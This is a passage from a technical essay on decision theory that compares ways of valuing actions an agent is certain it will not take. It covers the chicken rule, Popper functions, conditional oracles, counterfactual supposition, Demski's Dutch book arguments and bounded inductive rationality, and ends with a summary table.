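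The weakest point of both arguments is that they measure beliefs by bets. Levi acknowledges that his conclusion depends on this. Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), says that bets are a flawed measure of belief, and that CDT doesn't force people to predict their own actions anyway. When a person controls the event they are betting on, the bet changes their reasons for bringing it about. A strange betting price therefore doesn't necessarily show that they had no opinion beforehand.

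The strong thesis also requires people to give up opinions for no apparent reason. Someone may have good evidence today about what they will choose tomorrow. Tomorrow they will still have that evidence and remember what they concluded from it, but they would have to abandon the conclusion. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender could separate the part of the mind that forms beliefs from the part that chooses, and hide the prediction from the part that chooses. Demski's proposal has a similar structure, in which an agent decides with an early market state and a later state predicts its action.

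Alan Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and answers arguments about betting, agency and vacuity. In his example, you will choose between red and white wine at dinner. You may already have a probability for choosing red, and he sees nothing irrational in keeping it once you start to deliberate. He argues that if the thesis were true, every ordinary decision would leave a gap in a person's probabilities, which would threaten the usual formula for conditional probability and much else in the theory.

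For EDT the threat is direct, because the formula divides by the probability of the action. Rabinowicz thinks that EDT could survive with probabilities for consequences given actions and none for the actions themselves. But the gap can fill itself. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you are 95 per cent confident of a full box if you take one box and 5 per cent if you take two. Suppose you would also be 95 per cent confident of having taken one box if the box turned out to be full, and 5 per cent if it turned out to be empty. Then

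P(one box) = 0.95 × P(full) + 0.05 × (1 − P(full))

P(full) = 0.95 × P(one box) + 0.05 × (1 − P(one box))

and the only solution gives both a probability of one half. To keep the gap, you would have to do without some of these conditional opinions.

### Certainty without fatalism

Pamela Hieronymi goes further than the other critics and defends outright certainty about one's own choice. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, she imagines that neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your belief doesn't make you walk. To walk intentionally, you still have to decide to. Predicting and deciding answer different questions, *whether you will* and *whether to*, and different reasons bear on each.

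The accompanying handout discusses what Hieronymi, in *Decision and Prediction*, calls the happy cases, in which you are certain that you will do what you think you should. For example, you may be sure that you will marry your partner, for the same reasons that your best friend is sure of it. You still have to decide to marry, and the marriage is certain partly because your decision is certain. It would therefore be a mistake to plan around the marriage as you would your eventual death, as something no decision of yours can affect.

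Hieronymi denies that deciding requires you to consider in any detail a future in which you choose otherwise. This answers a possible objection, that being certain of your choice prevents you from considering such a future and therefore from deciding. You can settle whether two times two is four without imagining what it would be like if it weren't. The future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on your decision.

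This is a good reply for people, who can decide to marry because of what they like about the marriage. An EDT agent can't use it, because if it were certain that it would marry, it couldn't assign a value to *not* marrying.

### How the rule differs from the Spohn–Levi view

An agent that combines EDT with the chicken rule needs a positive probability for every action, so it has to reject the strong thesis and use the probabilities that Levi called "useless".

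The rule is much closer to the weak thesis. If the agent's theory is sound and the agent gives probability zero only to refuted actions, it has no certainty about its choice. But the weak thesis is only a claim about which opinions a deliberating person has, whereas the rule requires the agent to act against some opinions if it ever has them.

Levi also points out that an option with probability zero may still be a serious possibility, much as a fair coin could come up heads forever. His weak thesis therefore forbids ruling an option out, but allows giving it probability zero. The proof version of the rule fits this thesis because it responds only to a refutation. The probability version conflicts with it when, for example, an agent has to set a dial to an exact point on a continuous scale. There are too many points for each to have a positive probability, so the agent would have to take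 an action of probability zero without comparing any values, even though the agent has ruled nothing out.

The rule also limits what the agent can believe about its own rationality. Game theorists often assume that all players know they are all rational. As Rabinowicz explains, a player who knows this and can work out which moves are rational also knows that they won't make an irrational one. The weak thesis rules out that knowledge. An agent with the chicken rule is in the same position, and so is Pruss's perfectly rational agent if it knows that it is perfectly rational. Frederic Schick's remedy is to assume only that each player believes the *others* are rational. This is enough for a single round of play, but in a longer game a player may also need to predict their own later moves.

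One might adopt the rule because it agrees with the weak thesis. If a real choice requires more than one possible action, the rule ensures that a deliberating agent has the options it needs. Levi's worry that a theory of choice would leave the agent nothing to choose between resembles the worry about an agent that compares only the actions it hasn't ruled out.

But the agent's uncertainty about its choice is better seen as a by-product of the rule. The rule's inventors wanted correct values for the actions, and an agent that could get them some other way would lose nothing by knowing its choice in advance. The rule could also require bad choices in Hieronymi's happy cases. Someone who followed it and was certain that they would marry their partner would have to call off the wedding.

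## Other ways to value an action that has probability zero

An agent without the chicken rule needs another way to value an action it is sure it won't take. Most proposals replace the ratio in EDT's formula and allow the agent to know its own choice. A simple test is the five-and-ten problem with P(A=10) = 0, where the ratio gives 0/0 for taking the ten instead of the correct value, 10.

### Conditional probability as a basic notion

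EDT's formula defines the probability of u given a as P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a). One can also start from conditional probabilities and define an ordinary probability as a probability conditional on a tautology. Philosophers call a function of this kind a Popper function, after Karl Popper. It obeys the multiplication law

P(A=10 and U=10) = P(A=10) × P(U=10 | A=10)

If P(A=10) is positive, dividing both sides of the law by it gives the old ratio. If P(A=10) is zero, the law only requires that 0 = 0 × P(U=10 | A=10), which holds for any value of P(U=10 | A=10). An agent can therefore be certain that it won't take the ten and still be certain that it would get 10 dollars if it did. It then values the ten at 10 and takes it, so it was wrong to be certain that it wouldn't. Once it corrects this mistake, it is certain of taking the ten and can still value the five at 5.

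Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, considers this remedy for a case in which he gets 5 dollars if a coin lands heads and 1 dollar if it lands tails. He can leave the coin fair, which is worth 3 dollars on average, or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4, which is worth 2 dollars. If he is perfectly rational, he leaves it fair, and the value of loading it is undefined because loading it has probability zero, as in his post about Good's Theorem. But if that value is undefined, nothing guarantees how he will act, so the value seems to exist again. With a Popper function, the probability of heads given that he loads the coin is 1/4, even though he certainly won't load it.

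Pruss thinks that this introduces many complications and that basic conditional probabilities have problems of their own. He also wonders whether decision theory might apply only to agents that give every option a positive probability. The chicken rule is one way to build such an agent.

In the coin case, the figure of 1/4 comes from the description of the coin, not from the multiplication law. The law also allows an agent with P(A=10) = 0 to have P(U=0 | A=10) = 1, in which case it values the ten at nothing, takes the five and never discovers the error. A Popper function therefore allows the agent to have the right opinion about the ten, but doesn't supply that opinion.

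Actions that the agent can prove it won't take cause a further difficulty. In standard versions, every statement has probability 1 conditional on a contradiction. If the agent treats its theory T as part of logic, and T proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, then every payoff has probability 1 conditional on taking the ten. To avoid this, the agent has to give up that theorem when it supposes that it takes the ten, and it needs some way to decide what else to give up.

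### Limits of small mistakes

Another approach gives every action a small positive probability, calculates the ordinary ratio, and takes the limit as those probabilities go to zero. In the five-and-ten problem, the ratio is 10 × ε / ε = 10 for every positive ε, so the limit is 10.

Game theorists have used this method since 1975, when Reinhard Selten introduced trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both win a prize if both choose left. If both choose right, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium in the usual sense, even though both would win if they both chose left. Suppose also that each player's hand trembles, so that a player who means to choose right chooses left with a small probability ε. Choosing left then wins the prize with probability ε, and choosing right never wins it. Selten's test therefore excludes the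 equilibrium in which both choose right, however small ε is.

When the payoff isn't certain, the limit depends on how the mistakes occur. *Two Notions of Best Response* therefore gives an action of probability zero a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. An action counts as an evidential best response if some infinitesimal change to the probabilities gives every action a defined value and makes that action at least as good as the others. Suppose the agent is certain of taking the five, and the ten-dollar bill may be forged. The ten's value could be anything from 0 to 10. Taking the five passes the test because the agent might take the ten by mistake only when it is forged, and taking the ten passes because the agent might do so only when it is genuine. The test would exclude the five only if the ten were sure to pay more than 5.

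The ambiguity disappears under what the post calls subjective independence, meaning that the agent's action gives it no evidence about the rest of the world. One can then use the same probabilities for whether the bill is forged, whichever bill the agent takes. Under this condition, the best action by CDT's standard is also an evidential best response.

Subjective independence is easy to lose, as the post shows with a game against a wizard. The wizard casts a curse with probability 0.8 on even-numbered turns and 0.5 on odd-numbered ones. Eating a toad weakens the curse but is unpleasant. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

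| | Curse | No curse |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the toad | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Don't eat it | 0 | 1 |

On even turns, eating the toad is worth 0.26 and not eating it 0.2, so the player almost always eats it. On odd turns both are worth 0.5, and the player eats it half the time. Eating is therefore at least as good as not eating on either kind of turn. But if the player doesn't know which kind of turn it is, eating is evidence that the turn is even, and the probability of a curse given eating is 0.7. Eating then has a conditional value of 0.34 and not eating about 0.5, so EDT recommends not eating. Both actions have positive probability here, so ensuring that conditional probabilities are defined does not remove misleading correlations of this kind.

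### An oracle that is a limit of slightly wrong oracles

Jessica Taylor turned the idea into a full decision procedure in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. The agent has a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that compares conditional probabilities. All payoffs are 0 or 1, where 1 counts as winning, and a chance of getting 1 can represent a payoff in between. The agent asks the oracle whether winning is more probable given one action or the other, and takes the action the oracle indicates. In the five-and-ten problem, the five counts as 0 and the ten as 1.

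The oracle has to answer questions about a world that contains agents who consult it. Taylor therefore considers probability distributions over all possible oracles, including wrong ones, and defines the right kind in three steps.

1. A distribution is *fully mixed* if it gives every possible oracle a positive probability. Some of these oracles recommend the five and others the ten, so the agent takes each bill with positive probability, and both conditional probabilities exist.
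2. A second distribution answers questions about the first one correctly. In the five-and-ten problem, its answer is always the ten.
3. Take a series of such pairs in which the two distributions come ever closer to a single one. That limit is *reflective*, meaning that it answers questions about itself.

The full definition also allows averages of such limits. Taylor proves that a reflective distribution always exists, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used in the work on self-describing probabilities. Since the second distribution gives the answer "ten" at every stage, the limit does too, and the agent takes the ten with probability 1. Without the requirement about limits, the agent could be certain of taking the five, receive an arbitrary answer about the ten, and keep taking the five. Taylor describes that state as extremely unstable, because any positive probability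 of taking the ten would make the agent's estimate exact.

Taylor first thought the method could be extended to three or more actions by splitting the agent into parts that each choose between two options, but later found a counterexample. The first part chooses between a payoff of 0 and passing control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. In one stable outcome, the first part always passes control and the second always chooses 1/2. The second part avoids 1 because it expects that if it chose 1, the first part would have chosen 0.

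For example, suppose that in the nearby distributions the second part chooses 1 with a tiny probability δ, and that in 90 per cent of those cases the first part chooses 0. Choosing 1 then has a conditional value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, while choosing 1/2 is worth about 0.5. The value of choosing 1 stays at 0.1 as δ shrinks to zero. In the limit the first part never chooses 0, but the threat of that choice still keeps the second part from choosing 1. Selten's definition makes the players' mistakes independent, whereas the two parts of Taylor's agent consult the same oracle, so their mistakes can be correlated.

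The nearby oracles are also slightly wrong about the world. Taylor's agent judges an untaken action by what happens when the oracle errs, much as a proof-based agent may judge such an action by what happens if arithmetic is inconsistent.

A commenter on the post suggested the chicken rule instead, describing it as "in effect blackmailing the world model" into never proving that an action has probability zero. The reply was that this kind of oracle can't safely answer whether a probability is exactly zero. An agent that takes an action if and only if its probability is zero would make either answer false, as in the liar paradox.

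### Supposing the action

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment uses supposition to state the form that EDT and CDT share. In both theories, the value of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities one gives them on the supposition that one takes the action. In EDT, one supposes an action by conditioning on it, and in CDT, by considering what it would cause.

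Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, writes CDT in a way that makes it clear why no division is necessary. For each possible world w, a function would_a(w) gives the probability of every world w* that might result if the agent did a in w. Let C(w) be the agent's probability for w, and D(w*) how much it wants w*. Then

U(a) = Σ C(w) × would_a(w)(w*) × D(w*)

where the sum runs over all pairs of worlds w and w*. Say the agent is certain of being in a world where it takes the five. If it took the ten there, it would get 10 dollars. The value of the ten is therefore 1 × 1 × 10 = 10. The agent's probability for taking the ten doesn't appear in the denominator, because the formula starts from the worlds in which the agent takes the five and changes them.

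Not every version of CDT escapes the problem. In a footnote, Gallow observes that David Lewis's version in effect sets would_a(w)(w*) equal to the agent's probability for w* given both a and a hypothesis about what depends causally on what. If this conditional probability is defined as a ratio, it doesn't exist when P(A=a) = 0. This may be why Pruss says that causal decision theorists have the same problem.

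The other versions must specify where the function comes from. Gallow illustrates why this matters with a bet on a fair coin. The bet costs 50 dollars and pays 150 on heads, so the agent gains 100 or loses 50. Before the agent decides, a reliable oracle who sees the future announces that the coin will land tails. The value of betting depends on which rule the function follows.

| Rule for supposing that one bets | Value if sure of not betting | Value if sure of betting |
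|---|---|---|
| Use the coin's chance of heads, one half | 25 | 25 |
| Use that chance, but leave a world unchanged if one bets in it | 25 | −50 |
| Keep fixed everything that the choice doesn't cause | −50 | −50 |

Gallow defends the third rule, under which the coin stays on tails and the agent should not bet. The second rule, which philosophers call Strong Centering, only constrains worlds in which the agent takes the action. If the agent is certain that it won't bet, it considers no such worlds possible, so the rule doesn't affect the value of betting. The formula then assigns a definite value of 25 to a bet that the agent knows it would lose.

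Keeping fixed whatever the choice doesn't cause can also create problems. Kment discusses an example of Ahmed's about someone who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine what they will do. Let S be the statement that the past and the laws determine that this person won't raise their arm.

| | S is true | S is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | 10 | −1 |
| Don't raise it | 1 | −10 |

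Someone who doesn't raise their arm makes 1 dollar, since S is then true, and someone who raises it loses 1 dollar. But the usual form of CDT holds S fixed, because nobody can cause the past or the laws to be different. A person who is certain that they won't raise their arm is also certain of S, so CDT values raising it at 10 dollars. CDT recommends raising the arm whatever the person expects to do, even though everyone who does so loses a dollar.

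Kment proposes evaluating an action by what happens in the possible worlds where one takes it and every fact outside one's causal influence is as it actually is. If the past and the laws determine another action, there are no such worlds. Kment therefore evaluates each action on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. This is equivalent to using EDT if one assumes that those facts determine the choice. It gives the intuitive answer about the arm, provided that both actions have positive probability. But a deterministic program that is certain what it will do gives every other action probability zero, so evaluating those actions still requires dividing by zero.

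Pruss has a more general doubt about supposing. If a perfectly rational agent *cannot* choose badly, supposing that it does means supposing something impossible. If there is a one-cent bonus for being perfectly rational by nature, leaving the coin fair is worth $3.01. Loading it is worth $2.01 if one keeps one's rationality fixed, but $2.00 if one reasons that a rational agent wouldn't have loaded the coin. That difference is trivial, but Pruss notes that the bonus could instead be $10 for *not* being perfectly rational. Loading the coin would then be worth $2 on the first way of supposing it and $12 on the second. As in Troll Bridge, the action's value depends partly on what it would reveal about the agent.

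### Counterfactuals without a formula

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski stops looking for the one correct way to suppose an action and takes probability theory as a model. Probability theory doesn't specify how probable rain is, but it does require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1. A theory of counterfactuals might similarly allow agents many different opinions about what would happen if they acted otherwise, and require only that those opinions satisfy a few conditions.

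The most lenient version, which Demski calls Permissive CDT, mainly requires that if X would be true if the agent took a, and the agent does take a, then X is true. This is close to Strong Centering. The agent always takes the action that looks best by its counterfactual opinions, with no chicken rule and no forced exploration. It may still experiment when it expects the value of what it learns to outweigh what it gives up.

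In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent can value the ten at 10 while certain it won't take the ten, and it will then take it. It can also value the ten at 0, because it then never takes the ten and so never contradicts its main condition. Demski hopes to prove that agents of this kind would experiment enough to learn, at least when they know no action is catastrophic.

The approach also lets an agent cross Troll Bridge, which blows up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. If the agent's counterfactual opinions are that crossing yields 10 and staying yields 0, the usual argument against crossing fails.

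1. Suppose it is provable that crossing implies −10.
2. The conditional expectation of crossing is then −10. The counterfactual expectation can remain at 10, because no condition forces it to follow the proof.
3. The agent therefore crosses, and does so because it judges crossing to be better. That is a good reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.
4. So the supposed proof doesn't make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

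Without that proof, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations differ only within the supposition in step 1, and in reality they agree. One could make the troll blow up the bridge whenever an agent acts on counterfactual expectations that differ from its conditional ones. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who disagrees with EDT. Since agents that follow EDT don't cross either, nobody could get the 10, and the agent would no longer seem to be making a mistake.

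### Demski's bets against causal decision theory

Demski nevertheless rejects Permissive CDT because of a Dutch book argument that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Demski made the argument more rigorous in 2020.

In a small version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the transparent box holds 1 dollar and the opaque box holds either 10 dollars or nothing. A CDT agent gives probability 0.5 to taking one box. It keeps the contents fixed when it considers an action, so it values one-boxing at 0.5 × 10 = 5, but its conditional expectation for one-boxing is 10.

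1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers a bet for 2 dollars. If the agent takes one box, the bet pays the agent's winnings minus 5. If it takes both, the bet pays nothing.
2. The agent uses its ordinary probabilities to value the bet at 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.50, so it buys.
3. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 1 dollar. The agent now uses its causal expectations. On the supposition that it takes one box, it expects winnings of 5, so the bet is worth 5 − 5 = 0. On the supposition that it takes both boxes, the bet is void.
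4. The agent therefore sells, and has lost a dollar whatever it chooses.

One can divide all the sums in the bets by a thousand so that they don't influence the choice of boxes. The bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't know.

The argument assumes that the action has positive probability, because otherwise the conditional expectation would not exist and the agent would not pay anything for the bet. If p is the agent's probability for one-boxing, the bet is worth 10p × (1 − p) dollars, which is $2.50 when p is 0.5, about 10 cents when p is 0.01, and nothing when p is 0. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes can therefore keep valuing one-boxing at 0 without losing anything. The argument only requires its two expectations for taking both boxes to be equal, and they are.

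Demski acknowledges this gap and lists some grounds for assuming positive probabilities. One is the chicken rule, combined with the principle that one should give probability zero only to what one has refuted. So this argument can't show that an agent that drops the rule should still value untaken actions as EDT would. Demski also tried other ways to fill in the missing conditional expectation, such as Taylor's oracles, and tried paying the agent to accept the bet. But if the agent doesn't take the action, the bet is void and the bookmaker gains nothing.

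Demski also replies that real agents are rarely certain of their choices, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to agents that don't always follow it. For example, an agent that takes one box only when forced to explore keeps the bet on those occasions and may avoid a sure loss, but CDT would still have recommended selling the bet every time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give a separate argument with a similar conclusion. They describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extend it to a Dutch book in several steps.

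### Making the two expectations agree

Demski wants counterfactual expectations to come to match the conditional ones through learning rather than by definition. If they were equal by definition, the Troll Bridge proof would work again.

Getting the agent to learn this is hard. In the small Newcomb problem, suppose the agent weights traders' opinions by their money, much as a logical inductor does, and most of the money backs the view that the contents of the boxes don't depend on the choice. A rival trader bets that one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 1. If the agent takes one box and gets 10, the dominant view is that two boxes would have yielded 11. The rival's bet that they would have yielded 1 can never be proved right, because the agent didn't take two boxes. Demski suspects that the rival loses its money for good, even though its predictions about every action the agent takes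 are correct.

One remedy is to refund bets about actions the agent doesn't take, as in a decision market. Demski suggests a new kind of conditional contract whose price the agent doesn't calculate from the ratio of two ordinary probabilities. Its price wouldn't have to fall when someone proves that the action implies a bad result, as long as the bad result never happened. This departs further from the ratio than Popper functions do, since philosophers who reject the ratio as a definition generally still accept it whenever the denominator is positive.

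Refunded bets give no information about an action that the agent never takes, so Demski thinks this version would "most likely still need the chicken rule". The agent could still cross Troll Bridge, because it might cross due to its contracts rather than the rule. Demski had not yet constructed such contracts and described the proposal as a research programme.

### Testing promises by acting on them

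Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without values for untaken actions. In each of a long series of decisions, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is judged only on the rewards it receives.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a certain time. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two requirements.

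- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate only finitely often, the agent can ignore it. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by doing what it recommended, and the total reward in those tests must fall ever further short of what the hypothesis promised.

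In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that taking the five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the ten gives 1. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises a reward of 1. Every test of this hypothesis yields that reward, so the agent never gets evidence against it. By the second requirement, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1 in all but finitely many rounds. By the first, its average reward must then approach 1, which is only possible if it takes the ten in almost every round. The agent can't keep undervaluing the ten by never taking it, because it must test the hypothesis before rejecting it.

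Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis can bid no more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does and collects the reward. Suppose one hypothesis recommends taking the five and always bids 0.5, while another recommends taking the ten but starts with nothing. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so the second hypothesis can eventually bid 0.51. It wins, collects 1, and can outbid the first from then on. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimate does too.

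The same reasoning covers problems in which an option's value depends on the agent's choice. In one, the first option pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would contradict itself, because the other option would be better than whichever one it knew it would choose. The inductive agent learns to take the first option, because taking the second always yields 0. Its calculation never includes the 1 that the second option would supposedly have paid. Agents of this kind also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

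The theory doesn't require the agent to randomize, a demand that Oesterheld and colleagues consider implausible for a rational agent, but the agent still has to experiment. The hypotheses normally include, for every action, one that recommends the action and promises a reward of 1. Unless the agent's estimates are almost always 1 already, it has to test each of these hypotheses infinitely often. The tests can become so rare that they don't lower the average reward, but, as with exploration that becomes less and less frequent, this doesn't help if an action is fatal. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, so they don't cover a choice that the agent faces once. They concern the reward in each round, not how a choice affects later rounds.

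### The formulations compared

The table includes the versions that use the chicken rule. "Built in" means the agent behaves much as the rule requires without a separate clause for it.

| Formulation | What happens at probability zero | Is the rule needed? | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT with the ratio alone | The value is 0/0 | Yes, or a substitute | The agent may take the five forever |
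| EDT with the chicken rule | The agent takes the action; a sound agent that gives zero only to refuted actions never reaches this point | Yes | Values can exist and be wrong; refuses to cross Troll Bridge |
| Proof-based agent with an oracle | Every value becomes provable for a refuted action | Yes | Gives up if some action has no provable value |
| Modal UDT | A refuted action provably yields the best outcome | Built in | Refuses to cross Troll Bridge; can misjudge actions it would take only because of the rule |
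| Epsilon-chicken and exploration | The agent sometimes takes every action, so its value can be learned | Built in, or replaced by chance | Repeated bad actions, some of them possibly fatal |
| Popper functions | The value is a basic opinion of the agent's | No | Nothing makes the opinion correct |
| Limits of small mistakes, including conditional oracles | The value is a limit, or a range of possible limits | No | Correlated mistakes can give bad values |
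| CDT with a function for supposing | The value is defined | No | Someone must choose the right function; Lewis's version can still divide by zero |
| Permissive CDT | The value is whatever the agent believes would happen | No | Few limits on bad opinions; open to Demski's bets when probabilities are positive |
| Demski's conditional contracts | Bets on the action are refunded | Probably | Nobody has constructed them |
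| Bounded inductive rationality | The theory uses no probability for the action | No | Must keep testing ambitious promises; guarantees hold only in the long run |
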